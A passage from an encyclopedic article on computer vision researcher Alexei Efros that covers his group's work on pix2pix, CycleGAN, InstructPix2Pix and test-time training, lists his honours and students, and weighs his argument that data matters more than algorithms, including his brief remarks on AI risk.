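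To test the results, they showed people a photo beside its recoloured version for one second and asked which was fake. People chose wrongly 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from perfect colouring. For the same network trained on squared error, the figure was 21%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the three tasks as ways to pre-train a network. The table gives scores out of 100 on PASCAL for naming the objects in a photo, locating them and labelling every pixel.

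| Pre-training | Naming | Locating | Labelling pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 43.4 | 19.8 |
| Filling in regions | 56.5 | 44.5 | 29.7 |
| Colouring | 65.6 | 46.9 | 35.6 |
| Patch position | 65.3 | 51.1 | – |
| ImageNet labels | 79.9 | 56.8 | 48.0 |

The patch-position network scores higher here than in 2015 mainly because a later technique rescales its layers before retraining. All three tasks helped, but none helped nearly as much as labels did in naming objects.

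Two other approaches later replaced them. Contrastive learning, which became the main approach around 2020, trains a network to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same photo and different codes to different photos. Masked autoencoders, introduced in 2021, are again trained to fill in missing regions, but they use a newer type of network and have about three quarters of the picture hidden. Both methods matched or beat pre-training with ImageNet labels at locating objects.

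### Pix2pix: translation from paired examples

Image-to-image translation turns an image of one kind into a matching image of another kind, such as a sketch into a photo. The texture transfer that Efros developed with William Freeman was a forerunner. By 2016 researchers had separate programs for many such tasks, each with its own hand-designed measure of error. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) replaced them with a single program, pix2pix, which learns the measure of error as well as the translation.

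Pix2pix is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN trains two networks in alternation. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real. The discriminator can easily identify blurry images as fake, so averaging no longer helps the generator. Pathak and colleagues had already used adversarial training to sharpen the regions they filled in.

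In pix2pix the generator G starts from an input image x, such as a map, and the training data supply the correct output y, such as an aerial photo of the same place. The discriminator D sees the input together with the output. Leaving aside a little randomness in the generator, the objective is

E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x)))] + λ · E[‖y − G(x)‖₁],

where E means the average over the training examples. The discriminator trains to increase the first two terms, and the generator to decrease the last two. The third term, the L1 loss, adds up the absolute differences between the generated pixels and the correct ones, and λ was 100. On its own it gives a roughly correct but blurry picture, and the adversarial terms supply the sharp detail. When Isola and colleagues removed the L1 loss and hid the input from the discriminator, the generator produced almost the same picture whatever the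 input.

The discriminator judges overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels instead of the whole image. To choose that size, the researchers generated street scenes with each patch size and measured how many pixels an existing recognition program labelled correctly. It labelled 39% correctly with single pixels, 65% with 16-pixel patches, 66% with 70-pixel patches and 42% with the whole image. Isola and colleagues point out that judging by patches assumes distant pixels are independent, as Efros and Leung's texture synthesis does.

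When people saw a real and a generated aerial photo for one second each, they took the generated one for real in 18.9% of trials, compared with 0.8% with the L1 loss alone. Maps made from aerial photos fooled people in 6.1% of trials, which was not significantly better than the L1 loss alone, perhaps because errors are easier to see in the straight lines of a map. In colouring, pix2pix fooled people in 22.5% of trials, compared with 27.8% for the specialized method of Zhang and colleagues in the same test. The advantage of pix2pix was its convenience, since 400 building façades and less than two hours of training on one graphics card were enough for decent results. Artists soon used the published code for projects such as turning line drawings into pictures of cats.

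### CycleGAN and InstructPix2Pix

Pix2pix needs matched pairs of images, which don't exist for many tasks, such as turning a photo of a horse into one of a zebra in the same pose. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns from two unmatched collections instead, such as 939 photos of horses and 1,177 of zebras.

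An adversarial loss alone is not enough for this. It rewards the generator G for any convincing zebra, even one unrelated to the horse it started from, and G may turn every horse into the same zebra. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a second generator, F, to turn zebras into horses, and added the cycle loss

E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁].

The first term penalizes the difference between a horse photo x and F(G(x)), the result of turning it into a zebra and back. If all horses became the same zebra, F could not recover the different originals, and the loss would be high. The second term does the same for zebra photos y.

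The cycle loss rules out some wrong mappings but not all of them. If G consistently swapped two features, F could learn to swap them back without increasing the loss. In practice, the program sometimes exchanged the labels for trees and buildings. It also turned Monet's daytime paintings into photos of sunsets, until the researchers added a penalty for altering images that were already of the target kind. The method usually works, probably in large part because its generators change colour and texture more readily than shape, and when CycleGAN was trained to turn dogs into cats, it changed almost nothing.

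In a test like the one for pix2pix, people mistook CycleGAN's aerial photos for real ones in 26.8% of trials and its maps in 23.2%. None of the earlier unpaired methods exceeded 2.6%. These figures are not comparable with pix2pix's original results because the image processing and participants differed, but Zhu and colleagues also compared the two programs directly.

| | CycleGAN | Pix2pix |
|---|---|---|
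| Aerial photos taken for real, larger images | 37.5% | 33.9% |
| Maps taken for real, larger images | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Pixels correct, street photos made from labels | 52% | 71% |
| Pixels correct, labels made from street photos | 58% | 85% |

CycleGAN did at least as well as a model trained on paired images when people judged only whether an image looked real, but much worse when the output had to match the input. Paired images are therefore still useful when accuracy matters.

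In its best-known failure, CycleGAN received a photo of a man riding a horse and put stripes on both. The researchers attributed the error to the training photos, which contained no riders, an example of dataset bias. The photos that CycleGAN repainted in the styles of Monet and Van Gogh were Efros's own holiday pictures, mostly taken in France.

Diffusion models overtook GANs in the early 2020s. They learn to remove noise from images, and they generate a picture by starting with noise and removing it step by step. This avoids the unstable contest between two networks in GANs and works well with very large collections of captioned images. In *InstructPix2Pix* (2022), presented at a conference in 2023, Brooks, Holynski and Efros used a diffusion model to edit photos according to written instructions such as "make it afternoon". They had to create their own training pairs of images before and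 after an edit. The language model GPT-3 learned from 700 human-written examples and produced over 450,000 instructions with before-and-after captions, which the image generator Stable Diffusion turned into pictures. The program trained only on these artificial pairs but also worked on real photos. The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) calls it the first study to learn image editing from human instructions.

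### Test-time training

A recognition program usually stops learning once it goes into use, and it often fails on images unlike those in its training data. Torralba and Efros had measured this drop in performance in 2011. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) let the program keep learning from each new unlabeled image. The paper appeared at a conference in 2020.

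Their network has shared lower layers that feed two branches. One names the object. The other performs an auxiliary task, deciding whether someone has rotated the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The network first learns both tasks on ordinary labelled photos. When a new image arrives, the program does the following:

1. It makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image and rotates them. It knows the rotations, so it needs no label.
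2. It adjusts the shared layers in ten small steps to predict those rotations better.
3. It names the object using the adjusted layers.
4. It discards the adjustment before the next image.

An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes. The table gives the error rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and on the same photos with the heaviest of five levels of random noise.

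| | Original photos | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.9% | 50.5% |
| Training on both tasks, no updates in use | 8.1% | 49.4% |
| Updating on each image alone | 7.9% | 45.6% |
| Online version | 8.2% | 25.8% |

A single image therefore helps a little, but most of the gain comes from a long run of images with the same fault. The method suits a camera with a dirty lens better than a stream of unrelated photos. The online version also helped when the noise increased gradually.

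Better rotation prediction improves recognition only if the two tasks require similar changes to the shared layers. The gradients of their two losses must have a positive inner product, meaning they point in broadly the same direction. Sun and colleagues proved for a simplified class of models that a small training step on rotation prediction then reduces the recognition error. In the real network, the inner product correlated with the improvement at 0.93 across 75 test sets. Aeroplanes did not benefit, because a plane in an empty sky often has no obvious right way up, and black borders on many of the images revealed the rotation anyway. The method is also slow, since each prediction requires several rounds of training.

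*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) combined test-time training with the task of filling in hidden regions of an image. It describes the usual alternative as training on data that one hopes is broad enough to include whatever the program will encounter. By 2025 researchers were also using test-time training to handle long sequences. That year Sun and others used it in a video generator that made one-minute cartoons, and in a language model that takes in a long text by continuing to train on it as it reads.

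### Work from 2025 and 2026

Bhattad, Preechakul and Efros (2025), in *Visual Jenga*, asked whether a program can work out which objects in a photo depend on others. The program must remove objects one at a time, as in the game of Jenga, without leaving anything unsupported. Their method needs no new training and no model of physics. It blanks out each object in turn and has an image generator fill the hole several times. If the object is a cat on a table, many different things could take its place. If it is the table, the generator nearly always puts back something that can hold up a cat. The program scores each object by

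1 − (average CLIP similarity) × (average DINO similarity),

where CLIP and DINO are two existing networks that measure how closely the fillings resemble the original, with an adjustment for the object's area. It removes the object with the highest score first. If the fillings for the cat have similarities of 0.4 and 0.5, the cat scores 0.8. With 0.9 and 0.8, the table scores 0.28, so the cat goes first.

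The method chose the right order for 610 of 668 pairs of objects in indoor photos (91.3%), only slightly better than the 90.1% achieved by always removing the smaller object first. The difference was much larger on whole scenes. A human evaluator approved the full sequence for 40 of 56 scenes (71%), compared with 43% for the smallest-first rule. On 40 harder pairs, Bhattad and colleagues report the method's accuracy as 70% in one place and 65% in another, while the simple rules scored about 50%.

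Data attribution means finding which training images most influenced a given output of a generative model. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) tested attribution methods on models tuned on known example images, so that researchers could check whether a method found the right ones. More accurate methods were too slow for everyday use. One of them makes the model "unlearn" a generated picture, then checks which training images it has become worse at reproducing. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, including Efros, Zhang and Zhu, trained a feature space to imitate the unlearning method's results. Influential images lie close to the generated picture in that space, so a nearest-neighbour search can find them in a few seconds. This is between 2,500 and 400,000 times faster than existing methods, and Wang and colleagues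 report similar or better accuracy, including on Stable Diffusion. Because the search imitates the unlearning method, it probably also repeats that method's mistakes.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) examines whether vision models and language models converge on the same representations. In 2024, Isola and three colleagues had proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that as models improve, those trained on images and those trained on text increasingly represent the same things as similar. One can test this with captioned photos by finding each photo's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then counting how many they share. The size of the collection matters. Among a thousand photos, the closest match to a picture of a terrier may be any dog, so two models can share neighbours by capturing only the same broad categories.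 To share neighbours among millions of photos, they must also capture much finer differences in the same way.

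## Honours, students and public views

Efros has won prizes in computer vision and computer graphics, and two for teaching. Ko Nishino of Kyoto University lists most of them in a lecture notice, *講演のお知らせ* (西野, 2026).

| Year | Honour | For |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | CVPR Best Paper Award | "Putting Objects in Perspective", with Derek Hoiem and Martial Hebert |
| 2008 | Sloan Fellowship and Okawa Grant | Support for his research |
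| 2008 | Guggenheim Fellowship | Research in Paris, which he carried out in 2009 |
| 2010 | SIGGRAPH Significant New Researcher Award | Early work in computer graphics |
| 2013 | Helmholtz Prize | The 1999 texture synthesis paper, with Thomas Leung |
| 2017 | Helmholtz Prize, for two papers | "Recognizing Action at a Distance" (2003) and *Discovering objects and their location in images* (2005) |
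| 2017 | ACM Prize in Computing for 2016 | Data-driven approaches to graphics and vision |
| 2019 | Diane McEntyre Award | Teaching computer science |
| 2023 | Jim and Donna Gray Award | Undergraduate teaching |
| 2023 | Thomas S. Huang Memorial Prize | Research, service and mentoring |
| 2026 | SIGGRAPH Computer Graphics Achievement Award | Data-driven and machine learning methods for making and editing images |

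The Helmholtz Prize goes to papers that have had a large influence at least ten years after they appeared at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference. Nishino's notice lists the three prizes by the years of the papers: 1999, 2003 and 2005. The years in the table come from the IEEE PAMI Technical Committee's *The Helmholtz Prize*. The committee honoured seven papers in 2017, and Efros was an author of two of them.

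ACM announced Efros's 2016 prize on 19 April 2017, when he was 42. The award is for people in the early or middle part of their careers and comes with $250,000 from Infosys. ACM praised his "groundbreaking data-driven approaches to computer graphics and computer vision". The Huang prize, by contrast, recognizes long service to the field, and its criteria include mentoring (CVPR, 2023).

### Students and teaching

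ACM SIGGRAPH credits Efros with mentoring more than three dozen master's and doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Hoiem, who worked on recovering 3D layout from single photos, went on to the University of Illinois and won a young researcher award in 2014, according to the Computer Vision Foundation. James Hays, who worked with Efros on scene completion, later joined Georgia Tech. Jun-Yan Zhu, who led the CycleGAN work, returned to Carnegie Mellon as a professor, and Richard Zhang, who led the work on colouring photos, went to Adobe.

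Tim Brooks, lead author of *InstructPix2Pix*, and William Peebles both went from Efros's group to OpenAI, where they worked on Sora, a program that generates video from written descriptions. Efros and Jitendra Malik co-advised a more recent student, Toru Lin. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026) lists Lin's thesis as "Embodied Intelligence from Autonomous Experience".

Efros never took up theatre, but he told Communications of the ACM that he still practises his stagecraft twice a week in class. He also tries to talk his students out of looking down on the humanities. He tells them that "Shakespeare is going to be around much longer than Python" and that computer scientists are in fashion now, as physicists were in the 1960s and chemists in the 1930s.

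### The argument for data

In the same interview Efros said that he has had only one idea in his career and has been "milking it since undergrad". The idea is that researchers "fetishize intellectual contributions" such as algorithms, and forget that much of the world's complexity is in the data. His favourite example is animated film, which still doesn't look like the real world even though programmers know how light behaves and can simulate it. He thinks the algorithms are fine but the films lack data about the irregular detail in real scenes.

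In his slides for a 2017 lecture, *How to stop worrying and learn to love Nearest Neighbors*, Efros blamed "our scientific narcissism" for this neglect: "All things being equal, we prefer to credit our own cleverness." He illustrated this with three programs that detect faces in photos. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade (1998) fed pixels to a neural network. Schneiderman and Kanade (1999) fed measurements of local light and dark patterns to a simple statistical classifier. Viola and Jones (2001) compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in a chain of quick tests. In Mihai's account of a 2024 lecture, Efros said that the three worked about equally well, although textbooks now mostly cover Viola and Jones. He attributed the breakthrough to training on pictures without faces as well as pictures with them, which all three did.

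The example supports him on accuracy but leaves out speed. Viola and Jones reported that their detector was about 15 times faster than Rowley's. That gain came from the algorithm and made the detector practical for live video. An algorithm also helped choose the pictures without faces. Almost any picture can serve as a negative example, but useful ones are hard to find, so Rowley's team ran a partly trained detector on scenery and added its false alarms to the training set.

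The 2017 slides also contain a rough estimate of how many examples it would take to cover a subject.

| | Distinct things | Variations of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| English words | 100,000 | 5 | 500,000 |
| Objects in the natural world | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 billion |

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 examples, or six for each variation, so a new digit will nearly always resemble a stored one and a simple lookup should work. The 2.3 million photos that Hays and Efros used for scene completion come to about one for every 430 variations of natural objects. The numbers of variations are guesses, and Efros noted that they leave out the ways objects combine in a scene, which would make the total for natural objects far larger. Still, they help explain why a method can fail with thousands of images and work with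 millions.

Efros answered the objection that no brain could store so much by citing an experiment by Brady and colleagues (2008). They showed 14 people pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over about five and a half hours. The participants then saw pairs of pictures and picked the one they thought they had seen before. They were right 92% of the time when the other picture showed a completely different object, 88% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different state. Guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that people store a great deal of visual detail, but it doesn't show that they recognize things by looking them up.

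Efros also uses lookup to check more complicated methods. A program that captions a photo "a car parked on the side of the road" may appear to understand it, but the same caption fits many photos. If copying the caption of the most similar photo works about as well as a neural network, the network's score is weak evidence of understanding. Efros concluded that "our complacency" is a problem, as is dataset bias.

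In a 2024 lecture at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, "Are We (Still!) Not Giving Data Enough Credit?", Efros compared AI to the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers persuade villagers to add vegetables to a pot of water and stones, and everyone then praises the stones. In his comparison, the algorithms are the stones and the data are the vegetables. For a talk in Kyoto on 21 January 2026, he changed the title to "We Are (Still!) Not Giving Data Enough Credit in Visual Computing". According to the abstract in Nishino's notice, the talk would include examples of "very simple algorithms when used with the right data". Emphasising the right data is more careful than claiming that more data is always better, and it fits his work on dataset bias.

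### Evidence from language models

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This appears to contradict Efros's view, though whether it does depends on what counts as algorithmic.

The usual definition is broad. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, define algorithmic progress as a fall in the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to F, the number of arithmetic operations in training:

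C = k · log F + b.

Here k is the benefit of more computation, and b takes in everything else. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared smaller and larger models from the same family, because these share a training recipe, which they describe as "algorithms and data". The average was 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

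e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate is very uncertain, since different model families gave anything from 1 to 50.

Better data therefore counts as algorithmic progress under this definition. If a company retrains last year's model with the same program and amount of computation but on cleaner text, and the new version scores higher, b goes up. If Kaplan uses the term the same way, he is claiming that extra computing power was not the main cause of recent progress, and Efros could accept that without changing his mind.

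Several writers have tried to separate data from algorithms. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, the research group where Ho works, prefers the term "software progress" and suggests that most of it might come from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that trained old and new kinds of model on old and new datasets, and attributes most of the gains between 2019 and 2024 to the datasets. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar case from experience in the field. Its main exception is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model learns from answers to problems that a program can confirm are correct, but the essay notes that this also depends on a good set of problems.

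There is also evidence on the other side. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was a huge improvement on the earlier LSTM design, and that its advantage grows as models get larger. In computer vision, Efros's own field, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* separated the effects of algorithms, computing power and data in about a hundred programs that classify ImageNet photos. It estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

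The contributions of data and algorithms are also hard to separate because each makes the other more useful. Efros told Communications of the ACM that neural networks are powerful partly because they can "gobble up orders of magnitude more data" than earlier methods could. But that ability is a property of the algorithm. The later im2gps experiments showed that a nearest-neighbour program with a poor measure of similarity can't make the same use of the data. Conversely, one of the best-known advances in training language models was the discovery in 2022 that researchers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Most accounts would call that an algorithmic improvement, although the remedy was to use more data. Efros is probably right that researchers give data too little credit, but these results don't support the stronger view that the choice of algorithm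 hardly matters.

### Mimicry and "emergent objectives"

In *Learning from the ground up*, at the start of 2022, Efros distinguished two kinds of AI. Top-down AI tries to match people at tasks that people have defined, such as labelling images or writing text. He compared it to a student who skips the lectures and gets an A by cramming for the exam. Bottom-up AI ignores human tasks and labels and tries only to predict the world from what its sensors receive, in the hope that a general model of the world will emerge. His own work on self-supervised learning is bottom-up. He also recalled a definition he had heard from a young physicist in the Soviet Union in the 1980s: "AI is when a computer will want to write poetry."

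Efros developed this into a forecast in his 2023 slides, *Engineering AI vs. Science AI*, predicting that the field would split. Engineering AI would cover useful products such as self-driving cars and robot receptionists, and companies would do most of it. Science AI would use computers to understand living things, their societies and perhaps evolution itself. It would move closer to biology and psychology, and would take too long to interest companies. He described a similar goal of his own to *Communications of the ACM*, saying he would be delighted to have a working model of a rabbit's or a rat's vision by the time he retires.

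In the same slides he named two ingredients of "true AI", a focus on data and "emergent objectives", meaning goals that arise within a system rather than from its designers. He wrote that data ties a system to the world but alone is "just for mimicry and pastiche". He expected future GPT models to answer 95% of people's emails and to write bad poetry and mass-market romances. In his view, human creativity is a by-product of the complexities of life and has no shortcut. He offered no way to produce or recognize emergent objectives, so this part of his argument is hard to test.

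### Running out of text, and AI's mathematical proofs

Efros made two claims at the 2024 Heidelberg press conference that are easier to test. He said that text data had "already run out" because AI companies had used up 2,000 years of human culture. He was much more optimistic about images, video and touch data for robots, which he thought were in infinite supply. He also said that programs find new moves in chess and Go because these are closed systems with simple, well-defined rules. He would be surprised to see the same in literature, art or music, where "the search space is, in fact, infinite".

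In 2026 AI models proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Like chess, mathematics has explicit rules, and a computer can check a fully written-out proof. But the number of possible proofs is infinite, so an infinite search space doesn't in itself prevent novelty. A reliable way to tell good results from bad ones seems to matter more. No program can check a poem or a painting as it can check a proof, so the mathematical results are weak evidence about whether his prediction for the arts will hold.

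The proofs count against the idea that models without goals of their own can produce only pastiche, because they were new and the goal of finding them came from people. If training on checked answers was important to the models' success, as seems likely, the proofs are still compatible with a weaker version of his claim, that imitating human text is not enough.

The shortage of text matters more if Efros is right about data, because a fixed supply of human writing should eventually slow progress that comes mostly from better datasets. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* raises this worry. Models can get around the problem by producing their own training material, and Ho and colleagues think it likely that many recent models have trained on such synthetic data. In mathematics, a checker can throw out wrong answers, so the supply of good examples can keep growing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks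 won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* adds that software progress also means getting the same capability from less data, and concludes that shortages would slow AI down without stopping it. Efros may have been right that the best human text was nearly used up, but language models kept improving.

Efros told Quanta Magazine in October 2023 that ChatGPT had made him realize that people mostly speak in phrases they have heard before. Most of the time, he said, "we could be replaced by ChatGPT, and most people wouldn't notice". He found this humbling and a reason to try harder to avoid clichés.

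### AI risk

The same interviewer asked whether he worried about AI's danger to humanity. Efros said he greatly respected many of the researchers who had issued warnings, and that many of their points were valid. But he thought the biggest danger to civilization at that time came from people, and he called nuclear war and climate change much more pressing. Russia, where he was born, had invaded Ukraine the year before, and he said he was doing all he could to keep the war "topic number one". He ranked his worries by holding his hand at his head for Putin, at his shoulders for climate change and at his feet for AI, which he put at "fractions of a percent" of his concern about the other two.

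He was speaking about priorities in 2023 and did not dispute any particular argument for AI risk. Someone who expects the danger to grow as AI improves could accept his ranking for that year and still want to prepare early.
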